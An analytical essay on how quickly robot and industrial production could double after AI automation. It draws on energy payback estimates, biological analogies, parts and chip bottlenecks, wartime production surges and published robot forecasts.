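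Building the equipment to deliver the electricity takes far more energy than making the film. Adding batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises the payback time to about ten days. Cables, pylons and converters account for almost two-thirds of the energy.

The factories take energy to build as well. A smelting cell that makes aluminium for the cables has to run for 16 days before the energy used to make its output equals the energy that went into building it. If growth is slow, this hardly matters, because the cell produces aluminium for a year. But if the number of cells doubles every two weeks, most of them are only a few weeks old and have produced little. Binder adds up this effect over 36 processes. With g as the growth rate per day:

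1/g = 10.4 + 154 × g

The 10.4 is the payback time in days if building the factories took no energy. The second term is the energy used to build them, which matters more when growth is faster. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the power system could double in 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises this to 16 days. Without those delays, but with factories that take as much energy to build as today's, the system would double in 32 days.

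Parts of the design are unproven. Nobody yet produces this type of solar cell at scale, and the battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. The AI model Claude estimated the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many components.

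Even if the power system doubles in two weeks, the economy as a whole could take much longer. In Binder's input-output model, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months. After that, machine tools and steel limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could expand much faster with better designs, but is less confident about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

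### What animals and plants suggest

Davidson and Hadshar used biology to estimate the shortest possible doubling time. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build complex machines. Animals with brains might be a better guide, because robots would have to carry out complicated tasks. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggested that, even at the limits of technology, robot populations could double in days or weeks at the fastest.

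A reader compared this to treating a cheetah's speed as the fastest any robot could run. Evolution doesn't necessarily find the fastest design, so the reader thought animals should set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, since AI might do much better than evolution. But he didn't accept "lower bound" either, because fruit flies can copy themselves but can't rebuild an economy. He now treats the animal figures as an estimate of the maximum speed, one that could be too high or too low.

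Animals also have an advantage that most machines lack, as another reader pointed out. Their food already contains many of the compounds they need, so a kilogram of new tissue takes only about 1 megajoule to make. A kilogram of industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules, because its makers start from rock. The reader's estimate of how long machines need to reproduce their own mass comes from a simple division:

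copying time = energy to make a kilogram / power used by a kilogram of machinery

Industrial machinery uses roughly 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so the formula gives a doubling time of four months to three years. If machines could use materials that took only 1 megajoule per kilogram to produce, the doubling time would fall to one to twelve days, close to that of fruit flies.

Davidson answered that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still multiplies within days. The reader cited measurements of 1.3 to 4.5 days, but noted that duckweed has a very simple structure and absorbs carbon and minerals from air and water, so it doesn't have to crush or melt rock. Tiny machines could feed on plants and animals for a while, but the reader estimated that the land and sea hold only about a trillion tonnes of living matter. Once the machines had used that up, they would have to return to slower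 sources.

Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, carry power over long distances or form large, stable structures.

### Making the machines smaller

Carl Feynman, an engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series, estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for a machine shop that copies itself. He started from a doubling time of about a year for a shop with human workers and ordinary machines. Running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment shortened it, but the largest reduction came from making everything five times smaller.

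If a machine and the parts it makes are shrunk to one-fifth of their size in every dimension, a cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses each part in one-fifth of the time. The machine and the parts both have 1/125 of their original mass, so the machine produces five times as much relative to its own mass in the same period. This alone would shorten a one-year doubling time to about ten weeks.

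Tiny products would be of little use to people, so Feynman proposed letting the small machines multiply first and then build full-sized ones. He did not work out how to divide production between small and full-sized machines, and he listed ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions to the rule that smaller is faster. Energy also limits growth, because shrinking a lathe doesn't reduce the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of steel or make a solar panel collect more sunlight. If panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, even the fastest small machines could not double in number in less than eight months. A five-week doubling time would need something like Binder's thin film.

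### Nanotechnology and engineered organisms

Nanotechnology would take the same idea much further. One reader thought designing it might take much more computing power than exists, in which case people and ordinary robots would first have to build more chip plants. Another replied that a crude version would be enough to begin with. It might work only in a vacuum or at very low temperatures, but it could fill a beaker with copies of itself and run a billion experiments at once, so AI would hardly need the extra computing power. If that is right, a shortage of computing power would cause a delay only if even the crude version were very hard to design.

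The reader who compared food with rock doubted that small size was such an advantage. Separate microbes in water can absorb materials and lose heat quickly, but heat from a pile of small machines has to escape through the outside of the pile, as it does from one large machine. Each tiny machine also has to carry its own equipment for reproduction. An excavator's steel is made elsewhere, so more of the excavator's mass can do useful work.

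Energy would limit nanotechnology too. Binder argues that if tiny machines stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would have roughly the same energy requirements as the thin-film design and would still take weeks to double. If they did everything close to where they collected sunlight, the thickness of the panels would be the main constraint, and energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

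Engineered organisms might avoid some of the difficulties of designing nanotechnology, since living things can already multiply quickly. One reader proposed starting with 1,000 organisms the size of fruit flies, each weighing a milligram. If they doubled every two days, their total mass would reach a billion tonnes after 50 doublings, or 100 days. They would then merge and transform, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, into ten billion biological robots of 100 kilograms each.

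The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the food supply. The last doubling alone would add half a billion tonnes of tissue in two days, roughly the weight of two months of world grain production. Davidson also pointed out that metamorphosis changes a single organism and doesn't combine millions of them, and that larger animals generally take longer to reproduce. He was unsure how such creatures would receive instructions from an AI system.

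David Manheim, who had questioned the estimate for manual workers, thought designing these organisms would require a superintelligence's understanding of biology. The reader who proposed them replied that very good simulations might be enough.

### How much growth the Earth has room for

Davidson and Hadshar also used experience curves to ask how short doubling times could become before the Earth ran out of room for more robots. They assumed that energy would be the limit. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If robots were as efficient as people and used 5% of the sunlight, the Earth could support:

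10^16 watts / 100 watts = 10^14 humanoid robots

Companies had made fewer than 10^5 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so the number of robots could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. Starting from a doubling time of one year, they calculated that the final doubling time would be a few days if costs halve every 5 doublings, a few hours if they halve every 3, and less than a second if they halve with each doubling. They concluded that robots could reach the growth speeds suggested by fruit flies and rats before running out of energy.

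The weak point is the small starting number of humanoids. They can double 30 times because hardly any exist, but the world already has many power stations, mines and steelworks, so those industries have far less room to grow. Robots can't keep doubling every few hours unless the industries that supply them do too. Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that energy use could rise by only three to four orders of magnitude.

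According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold, or between 11 and 12 doublings. Binder's figures imply an increase of only about 330-fold, because the world now uses about 18 terawatts and covering all land with the thin-film panels would supply about 6,000. The table shows the final doubling time in each case if the first doubling takes a year and costs throughout industry keep falling.

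| d | Humanoids grow a billionfold | Energy grows 3,000-fold | Energy grows 330-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 3 hours | 1 day |
| 3 | 9 hours | 25 days | 53 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 74 days | 114 days |
| 10 | 46 days | 164 days | 204 days |

If d is 3, the doubling time falls to about 25 days, not nine hours. With the slower learning that wartime data suggest, the doubling time would still be several months when the energy ran out.

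Materials might run short before then. Binder estimates that the thin-film panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Binder expects copper to run short only after panels cover most of the land, but the 1.5 billion tonnes of copper resources in the same calculation would be enough for panels on less than a third of the land. Covering farms and forests would also have drawbacks that the energy figures leave out.

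Fusion would not remove the limit, because it adds new heat to the Earth, whereas most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the planet anyway. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, so adding 10^16 watts from fusion would raise its heat input by 8% and warm it by roughly 5°C, before counting further effects on the climate.

Forethought estimates that solar power in space could increase energy capture another billionfold, enough for 30 more doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow as it nears the Earth's limits, until machines can gather energy and materials elsewhere.

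## What factories, parts and past production surges allow

The Earth's limits would matter only after many doublings. During the first few, people would still build and run most of the factories, so past expansions of industry are a useful guide. Denain and Rivière focus on this early stage. They estimate how many robots ordinary companies could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, which would make demand almost unlimited.

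### How many robots companies make now

The table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025, with doubling times from the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

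If the humanoid trend continued until 2031, companies would be making about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably an anomaly. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't do much useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since customers already use those machines for inspection and security.

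Humanoid production has nevertheless kept growing almost as fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 2025 total as Denain and Rivière. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 followed in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same firm's data. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, a doubling time of about seven months.

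Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts of 19,100, 22,000 and, for Chinese makers alone, more than 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a higher figure from a Chinese industry group. The growth rates agree better than the totals. The lowest count rose 3.7-fold in a year, from the 5,100 given in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The market researcher IDC's count rose 5.3-fold, to nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). These increases imply doubling times of about six and five months, respectively.

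The estimates differ partly because they count different robots. The International Federation of Robotics puts 2025 sales at only about 7,000, according to a press release reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), because it counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. Many of the best-selling models are shorter.

Few of the robots do productive work. In Counterpoint Research's data for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories install that many conventional industrial robots every two or three days.

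Some of the current demand for humanoids may not last. Institutions and companies bought most of the 2025 robots to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), and they may need fewer once they have enough data. But uses are becoming more varied. The share of shipments going to research, education, shows and government data centres fell from 84% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

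Market forecasters expect growth to slow. In April, IDC (2026) predicted that annual humanoid shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030, and by September it had raised the figure to more than 750,000. Even under the higher forecast, shipments would double only about once a year from 2026.

Installations of robotic arms, which do far more industrial work, are growing much more slowly. They rose by 11% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At the growth rate those forecasts imply, installations would take ten years to double.

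### How long factories take to build

Even with unlimited demand, companies can't raise output far above its trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière find that building a factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, but could take six to nine with unlimited money. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more. Converting an existing plant is quicker there: Ford switched a factory in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months.

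Denain and Rivière estimate how many factories a boom would need by starting from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. If it reaches 60% of that target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

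Denain and Rivière's estimate of how many people the plants would need may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's plans imply more staff than their range, but they expect large plants to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 workers would be few for an industry with almost unlimited demand, and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills. Workers could train while the factories are being built.

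These figures cover only the plants that assemble robots. Most of a robot's parts come from other companies, which would have to expand too.

### Which parts would run out first

Denain and Rivière divide the world's annual production of each part by the number that one robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. Companies make 7 billion cameras a year, for example, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

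Precision reducers are the scarcest parts. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Load-bearing joints such as the thighs use planetary gearboxes. Companies make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, because companies make 2 million a year and each robot needs four. Production of strain-wave gears, which fit into small joints such as wrists, is enough for about a million humanoids a year.

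If humanoid production kept doubling every seven months and gear production stayed the same, robot makers would reach the limit of 500,000 in 2028. They would probably run short of gears sooner, because the calculation assumes that every gear in the world goes into humanoids.

More dexterous robots would need many more gear reducers. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, Tesla's Optimus has 28 powered joints in its body and another 50 in its hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that each hand has roughly 50, and that demand for reducers could triple or more if other companies adopted similarly complex hands. But much warehouse and light factory work doesn't need such hands, and better software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do precise tasks.

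Gear makers could expand considerably because making reducers requires micrometre precision, which is far less demanding than chipmaking, and doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a large rise in demand.

McKinsey, a consultancy, is less optimistic about strain-wave gears. A few companies make most of them, using specialised tools and measuring equipment, and new production takes a long time to qualify. McKinsey considers the risk even greater for planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into straight-line movement. It also warns about force sensors, which need careful calibration, and rare-earth magnets. China does about 90% of magnet processing and refining, so its export rules could delay robot makers elsewhere.

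A boom would remove one cause of the scarcity of parts. Suppliers won't invest in large production lines while robot makers order so little, and robot makers can't lower their prices until suppliers invest. A large and lasting rise in demand would give suppliers a reason to build, but they would still need as much time to make and test the new equipment.

### What companies could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière then suppose the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. The last column gives the average doubling time, starting from their assumed production rate of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027.

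| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Doubling time from the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if gear makers expand aggressively | 6–8 months |
| Above 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Under 6 months |

The starting point looks reasonable so far. Third-quarter shipments equal an annual rate of about 64,000. If that rate doubles every nine months, as Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, it will be slightly above 200,000 by then.

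The capability jump is much less certain. The estimate that companies could make five to ten million humanoids a year assumes that robots become good enough to replace most manual workers, and the tests described earlier show that current robots are not. Under the same assumption, Denain and Rivière give a central estimate of 8 to 15 million a year for quadrupeds, which are simpler to make.

### Converted car factories

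Todd calculates that converted car factories could make nearly a billion robots a year, about a hundred times the upper end of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. Most of the difference arises because Todd measures a factory's capacity by weight.

An estimate based on floor space is very different. If car factories produce 0.1 cars per square foot and humanoid factories produce 0.09 robots, the plants that now make 90 million cars would make only about 80 million robots. This estimate is also weak, because the robot figure comes from one plant that has not reached its target. Robots are smaller than cars, and an experienced manufacturer might make more of them in the same space, although each robot has many joints to assemble and test.

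Parts are a bigger problem for the estimate. Building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary gearboxes a year, 2,000 times as many as companies make now. To reach that in five years, the gear industry would have to double its output every five and a half months. Converting car assembly plants to build robots wouldn't supply the missing gearboxes, although some car transmission makers might switch to robot gears.

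A reader of Todd's post raised a similar objection. Large car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and a shortage of one part can stop the plant. The reader argued that humanoids are closer to surgical robots or chip-making equipment than to cars, because they have many moving parts with tight tolerances and each robot needs calibrating. People still built such machines by hand in laboratories, and the reader expected mass production to take 20 years.

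The point about suppliers is sound, but companies have moved beyond laboratory production. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Calibration hasn't stopped production from growing several-fold in a year, though most of those robots don't have to do precise work all day.

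Todd acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain and expects much slower growth if companies can't use car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year, as Tesla's did in its fastest years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past, but offers no evidence for that range.

### Whether chips would be the bottleneck

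Binder argued that chips are too small a part of the economy's equipment to limit growth. One reader of Binder's series replied that the cost of chips matters less than whether extra spending can quickly expand the chip industry, which is very complex and has long lead times. The reader thought chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not the first.

There should be enough AI chips for the first few million robots, if robots' own demand is considered alone. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips can handle the computing for about 30 robots working around the clock. Ten million robots would therefore need about 2.7 million chips, and the industry already makes several million a year. McKinsey likewise finds no general shortage of computing hardware for humanoids. Robot makers can buy suitable chips, but they struggle to combine them into a control system that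 responds quickly and meets safety standards.

A billion robots would need about 270 million AI chips. Ten million robots would need the same number if matching a human brain took a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes. Either case would require a huge expansion in chip production, and data centres would compete for the same chips.

Like mine owners, chip makers could make up for slow construction by starting new plants well ahead of demand, and they could probably raise the money because the chips would be so valuable. But they would also need far more lithography machines, and the one company that makes the most advanced kind produces only a few dozen a year. Its specialised suppliers would all have to expand before it could make more.

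Another reader suggested that this might apply only to the most advanced chips. Older designs don't need the same machines, so more companies could make them. A robot's motor controllers can use older chips, but the AI models that direct robots would run much less efficiently on them.

Chip supply therefore threatens the later doublings more than the first ten million robots. Gears are more likely to run short first because robot makers already need them in large numbers, but gear factories are much easier to copy than chip factories.

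### Past surges in single products

Denain and Rivière also examine how fast companies expanded production when a war suddenly created demand. They give yearly multipliers, which are easy to convert:

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.693 / ln(yearly multiplier)

American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before → during | Doubling time before → during |
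|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 → 2.8 | 37 → 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 → 4.47 | 9 → 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 → 1.91 | 30 → 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 → 4.65 | No growth → 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 → 1.32 | 80 → 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 → 1.7 | No growth → 16 months |

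The rubber industry had the highest multiplier because it started from almost nothing. Even with heavy government funding, it took four years to build. Tank production was already growing quickly before the surge, so only part of the final rate came from the war.

Denain and Rivière label the drone figure as world production of first-person-view drones, the small kind that a pilot steers through a video link. But they also report that makers of these drones grew from small workshops to producing more than 2 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of only 32% a year. The figure probably covers a much broader category of drones. The workshops' growth is still evidence that companies can expand quickly without first building large factories, at least for a simple product.

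Artillery shells are simpler than humanoids, and Western governments wanted many more of them, yet production took 16 months to double. In the Second World War, governments could order car makers to produce weapons, but the United States and the European Union did not reorganise their economies that way for Ukraine. If private demand for robots had to compete with other purchases, shells might be a better comparison than fighter planes.

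Denain and Rivière find that the yearly multiplier on production rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable. For quadrupeds, these factors give a doubling time of five to eight months. For established products such as robotic arms and drones, they give 10 to 16 months. The range for arms should be a little wider. Their production grows by about 9% a year, so the lower factor gives a yearly multiplier of 1.09 × 1.4, or about 1.5, which means production doubles in 20 months.

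The same method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, several times more than the estimate based on factories and gears. The lower estimate is more credible because it allows for the delay before new capacity opens, most of which is left out of a yearly multiplier taken from a surge already under way.

Denain and Rivière are unsure whether wartime production is a fair guide to robot production. Robots that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any weapons programme, but companies can't command other industries to supply them. Both also expect wartime demand to end. Production fell sharply when the orders stopped, which would make owners cautious about building factories that take years to pay for themselves.

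### Why products can grow faster than economies

Whole economies have never grown nearly this fast. The next table compares some of the fastest national expansions with products that grew quickly in peacetime. The American output figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Federal Reserve, the Japanese and Chinese figures from official national statistics, and the electric car sales from the International Energy Agency. The smartphone figures are industry counts, and the solar figure is the long-run growth rate mentioned earlier.

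| What grew | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone sales, 2009–2013 | 1.56 | 19 months |
| Electric car sales, 2012–2021 | 1.56 | 19 months |
| Solar panels, all ever made | 1.37 | 2.2 years |
| US industrial production, 1940–1943 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| US real GDP, 1940–1944 | 1.15 | 4.9 years |
| China's real GDP, 1980–2010 | 1.10 | 7 years |
| Japan's real GDP, 1955–1973 | 1.09 | 8 years |

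Production of a good can grow quickly while it is a small part of the economy, because it can draw workers, steel and electricity from other industries. An industry that uses 0.1% of a country's resources will use about half of them after nine doublings. Even with enough demand, it can't then double twice more unless the economy grows or the product takes fewer resources to make.

Humanoids have a lot of room to grow in this way. According to IT之家, buyers spent about $740 million on them in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion at an annual rate, in a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. At constant prices, ten doublings would bring spending to a little over 1% of world output, and fifteen would bring it to about two-fifths. The first ten doublings could therefore happen with little effect on other industries, except the few that make scarce parts.

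Electric cars show how growth slows once a product's market is no longer small. Annual sales rose from about 120,000 in 2012 to 6.6 million in 2021. They then reached about 17 million in 2024, as the doubling time lengthened to just over two years. By then the industry had become a large user of batteries, and many of the keenest buyers already had an electric car.

The American war economy both moved resources between industries and put idle people to work. The military's share of output rose from about 2% to about 40%, and car companies stopped making cars for civilians. Unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to about 1% in 1944. Real GDP grew by 77% in those four years, but the country could not have repeated this in the next four, because it had already employed nearly everyone who wanted a job. The exact increase is uncertain because most of the additional output was weapons, which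 had no ordinary market price.

Japan and China kept growing for decades. Both could copy technology from richer countries, and both moved large numbers of people from farms into factories. China invested more than 40% of its output in some years. These conditions are the closest historical match to Binder's automated economy, yet they produced a doubling time of seven years instead of one.

Part of the difference is that much of China's investment went into housing, roads and other things that don't make machines, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy concentrates on machinery, metals and construction. But the main reason is that China could move each farmer into a factory only once, and investment couldn't produce more workers.

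### How far the historical evidence reaches

Past production surges are directly relevant to the early years, when people do most of the work and robots are a small industry. They suggest that production of a complex product can double every six to twelve months for several years, after a delay of at least six months while the first factories are built. They also make it doubtful that humanoid production could grow from thousands to a billion in five years without help from robots or much better AI.

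The national booms are much weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, because each depended on a workforce that grew by a few per cent a year at most. Binder's account predicts slow growth in an economy that still needs people, so the booms don't count against the claim that removing that need would make growth faster. But the speed of wartime fighter production doesn't support the claim, because the fighter factories got their aluminium, machine tools and workers from an economy that was growing far more slowly.

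History can still test parts of the models, because real factories took time to build and industries had to wait for one another, as they do in Binder's calculations with construction lags. Evidence about labour has to come from robots themselves. The world has more than three billion workers, and their number grows by about 1%, or 35 million, a year. If one capable robot can replace four full-time workers, as Binder assumes, about nine million new robots a year would match that growth, which is roughly when robots would begin to matter to the labour supply.

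Nine million robots is near the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. Above that level, robots rather than people would account for most of the growth in the workforce, which has never happened in any country.

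## Putting dates on the growth curve

The critic who debated learning curves with Davidson ended by suggesting that he add dates to the headline chart's time axis.

Without dates, the chart doesn't show how fast production grows, because stretching every doubling by the same factor leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If costs halve every three doublings, ten doublings take just over two years when the first takes six months, and about 30 years when the first takes seven years. A government would have half a presidential term to respond to the faster growth and a generation to respond to the slower growth.

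### A curve with stated inputs

The calculation starts at full automation (year 0) and assumes that the first doubling takes one year and that owners reinvest all net output. It also assumes that costs halve every d doublings as experience accumulates, and that doubling times shorten in proportion, to a minimum of three months. The table shows how many years growth would take under these assumptions alone, and is not anyone's forecast.

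| d | 10 doublings, no floor | 10 doublings, with floor | 30 doublings, no floor | 30 doublings, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 13.1 | 13.7 |

The three-month floor on doubling time removes most of the sensitivity to d between 1 and 5. Thirty doublings take almost four times as long at d = 5 as at d = 1 without the floor, but only about a quarter longer with it. At d = 1, the doubling time falls to three months after just two doublings, and the other 28 take seven years however fast engineers learn. The floor makes little difference at d = 10, where the doubling time doesn't reach three months until after the twentieth doubling.

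For industry as a whole, ten doublings, or a thousandfold rise, are a better guide than thirty, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth leaves room for only about eight to twelve doublings of energy use. Thirty doublings make sense only for something that starts from almost nothing, such as the number of humanoid robots.

The three-month floor is a guess and may be optimistic. In Binder's model, a thin-film power system could double in about two weeks, but the rest of the economy still needed five and a half months to double even when energy was free. Reaching three months would require much faster ways of making machine tools and steel.

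The calculation also simplifies a great deal:

- All industries grow at the same rate and learn at the same rate.
- Cumulative production doubles whenever output does, which is too generous to old industries such as steel.
- Full automation arrives everywhere on one day.
- Demand never runs short, and ores don't get poorer.

### Which inputs move the date most

The next table starts from the middle case, with a d of 3 and a three-month floor, and changes one input at a time. Times are in years after full automation, with the difference from the middle case in brackets.

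| Change | Thousandfold growth | Billionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Owners reinvest half of net output | 8.7 (+4.1) | 13.7 (+4.1) |
| First doubling takes four years | 7.6 (+3.0) | 12.6 (+3.0) |
| Slow learning (d = 10) | 7.5 (+2.8) | 13.7 (+4.1) |
| Six-month floor | 5.9 (+1.3) | 15.9 (+6.3) |
| Somewhat slower learning (d = 5) | 5.8 (+1.2) | 10.8 (+1.2) |
| Fast learning (d = 1) | 3.5 (−1.1) | 8.5 (−1.1) |
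| Ten times as much automated industry at the start | 3.8 (−0.8) | 8.8 (−0.8) |
| One-month floor | 4.4 (−0.3) | 6.0 (−3.6) |

The reinvestment rate has the largest effect on how long thousandfold growth takes. Halving either reinvestment or factory productivity would double the length of every doubling until doubling times reach the floor. If owners reinvested only a fifth of net output, thousandfold growth would take almost 22 years. The slow first doubling has the second-largest effect, adding three years only once because the delay comes from rebuilding the economy.

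The order changes for billionfold growth, where the floor matters most because most of the thirty doublings happen at the fastest possible speed. Any ranking also depends on how far each input moves, and a d of 10 is further from the middle case than a d of 1.

A more cautious curve combines the slow start with half reinvestment. Binder found that reinvesting half instead of everything adds only about two months to the first doubling, so the first doubling can stay at four years while later ones take twice as long as in the middle case. Output doubles after 4 years, reaches eight times its starting level after 6.8 years, and a thousand times after 10.7 years. The middle case reaches the same levels after 1.0, 2.4 and 4.6 years.

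Even the cautious curve is faster than Binder's own transition model for the first few years. It reaches fourfold growth after 5.6 years, while Binder's model takes 6.6 years with half reinvestment and a half-year construction lag. The cautious curve treats the rebuilding as finished after one doubling, and it includes learning, which Binder leaves out.

Pushing several inputs in the same direction gives a much wider range. Thousandfold growth takes 2.4 years with fast learning, a one-month floor and full reinvestment, and almost 17 years with a d of 10, half reinvestment and a slow start. These extremes are less likely than the middle of the range unless the inputs are correlated. They might be, since AI that learns quickly could also shorten construction.

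### How fast the published robot forecasts run

Forecasters measure time from different events, so their calendar dates are hard to compare. Converting the forecasts to doubling times separates the speed of growth from the starting date.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder counts years from full automation and gives no calendar dates. With machines running day and night, the number of robots grows from 20 million around year 4 to hundreds of millions by year 8. If the later figure is 300 million, the number doubles about once a year. Binder compared the early build-up with Denain and Rivière's range for 2030 and found the two broadly similar, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories open.

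Lee is sceptical about the starting date but expects growth that is not much slower. In his *Asterisk* debate with Cotra, he estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human-level abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings, so even if that took 20 years, the number of robots would double about every 18 months.

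Lee bases this partly on his own failed forecast. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee doesn't think they needed a major breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back, and a model based on how fast factories can copy themselves would leave out all three.

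Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI described a much faster build-up in a 2025 podcast. In the scenario they considered most likely, AI can do all cognitive work by about 2035 and the economy grows by 10% a year. Robots follow about three years later, with hundreds of millions or even billions of them by 2038. Sevilla and Edelman no longer trust their forecast once it reaches 2040.

They imagined companies buying robots in ever larger batches. The first $100 billion buys a million robots at $100,000 each. If those prove useful, companies spend $1 trillion and then $10 trillion, the second of which buys 100 million robots. A billion robots at that price would cost $100 trillion, most of a year's world output, so the top of their range requires much cheaper robots.

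This growth would also be much faster than past production surges. Growing from 10,000 robots to 300 million in three years means doubling about every two and a half months. If five million humanoids existed by 2035, their number would need to double only about every six months, a rate some wartime industries achieved.

Edelman's own rule of thumb for AI infrastructure suggests a longer timeline. Each tenfold expansion takes about a year longer than the one before, because larger projects take longer to plan and build. If robots followed the same rule, the four tenfold steps from 10,000 to 100 million would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 years, which is the fast end of Lee's range.

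Edelman also disagreed with how *GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, treats investors. The model's investors weigh the possible futures and invest accordingly. Edelman expects real investors to wait for results and to spend roughly ten times what an industry currently earns. Robot makers would then have to sell useful robots before anyone financed the largest factories.

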